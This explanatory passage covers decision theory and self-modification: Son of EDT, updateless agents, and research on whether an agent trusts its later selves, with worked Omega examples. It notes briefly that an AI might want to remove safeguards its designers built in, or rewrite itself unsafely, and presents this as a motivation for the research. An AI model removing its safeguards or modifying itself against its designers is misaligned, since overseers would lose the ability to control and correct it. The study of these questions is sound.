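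Wyeth doesn't think Son of EDT would behave much less reasonably than an updateless agent, except perhaps around the time of its creation. He admits it is clearly unsafe to let a new agent rewrite itself unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it. But he blames this on an unforgiving environment, which would be a problem for any decision theory. By the time the agent has "grown up", it may make only sensible changes.

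Wyeth sees it as a theoretical drawback that evidential decision theory recommends its own replacement. An agent that follows it might undergo increasingly arcane changes and end up with a policy that fits no simple description. He suspects that one could still analyse the agent's behaviour in the problems that matter, and he leaves open whether a single unified theory of rationality exists.

### When an earlier self trusts a later one

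Whether an agent will want to replace itself depends on whether it trusts its later selves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it has no preference for modifying that self when given the chance to choose from some set of modifications. They study trust partly for AI safety, because a designer who builds safeguards into a system needs to know that the system won't want to remove them.

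An agent can trust its later self's beliefs without trusting its decisions. Before the toss, an updateful agent agrees that it should believe the coin landed heads if Omega reports heads. But it objects to its later self then refusing to pay, and would rewrite that self to pay if it could. Requiring today's beliefs to match the expected value of tomorrow's is therefore not enough to make an agent endorse its later self's decisions.

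An updateless agent that chooses a whole policy at once has no such reason to rewrite itself, provided that its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. For example, instead of altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to use the iron and then behave exactly as the altered robot would have. Both policies earn the same payoff, so self-modification is never strictly better.

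Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it doesn't involve real trust. The agent makes one enormous choice, and its later selves only carry it out. A realistic agent has to think again when it reaches a situation, so an account of trust should apply even when the earlier self can't predict the later self's choice.

Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chooses an action for one situation at a time, but Dai found that it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses one again after learning that this is the second time. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other self pressing green, the expected value of pressing green is $10g and that of pressing red is $5(1 − g), so it presses red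 whenever g is below 1/3. It would then prefer to rewrite itself to press green both times.

To prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues therefore assume that these failures don't arise. They make several other assumptions, including that each modification changes the response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They consider this last assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

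An agent that meets these conditions pays Omega, but whether its trust is justified depends on its prior. An earlier self with the prior that favoured No-mega would distrust a successor that had corrected the mistake and planned to pay, and would rewrite that successor if it could. An earlier self's approval therefore shows that two stages of an agent are consistent, but not that either has sensible beliefs.

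Demski and colleagues recognize that this is a serious problem for an agent with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They hope that such an agent can act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage, and they illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. On that toss, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. If the agent sees ten heads in a row in practice, the probability of another head is 11/12.

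In one version of the game, Omega pays on tails if the agent would have handed over the $10 after seeing those same practice tosses. Paying then has an expected value of (1/12 × $100) − (11/12 × $10), a loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10, averaged across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads then also earns money when the practice tosses go differently, so the agent should pay regardless of the practice tosses it saw. As in the game with two random bits, the agent should respond to whatever Omega holds fixed. More generally, an updateless agent acts updatefully in a situation if its choice there has a negligible effect on what happens in other situations and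 on how likely each situation is.

To extend this to the agent's own reasoning, Demski and colleagues need to define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to every belief state the agent might reach. But a sentence that spells out all of an inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced yet, so the inductor has no probabilities for reaching these states. Sam Eisenstat found a way to assign these probabilities so that each change in the inductor's prices is ordinary conditionalization on "tomorrow's prices will be these". However, his conditions are loose enough that an inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and then every change of mind is evidence to which it had given a probability of zero.
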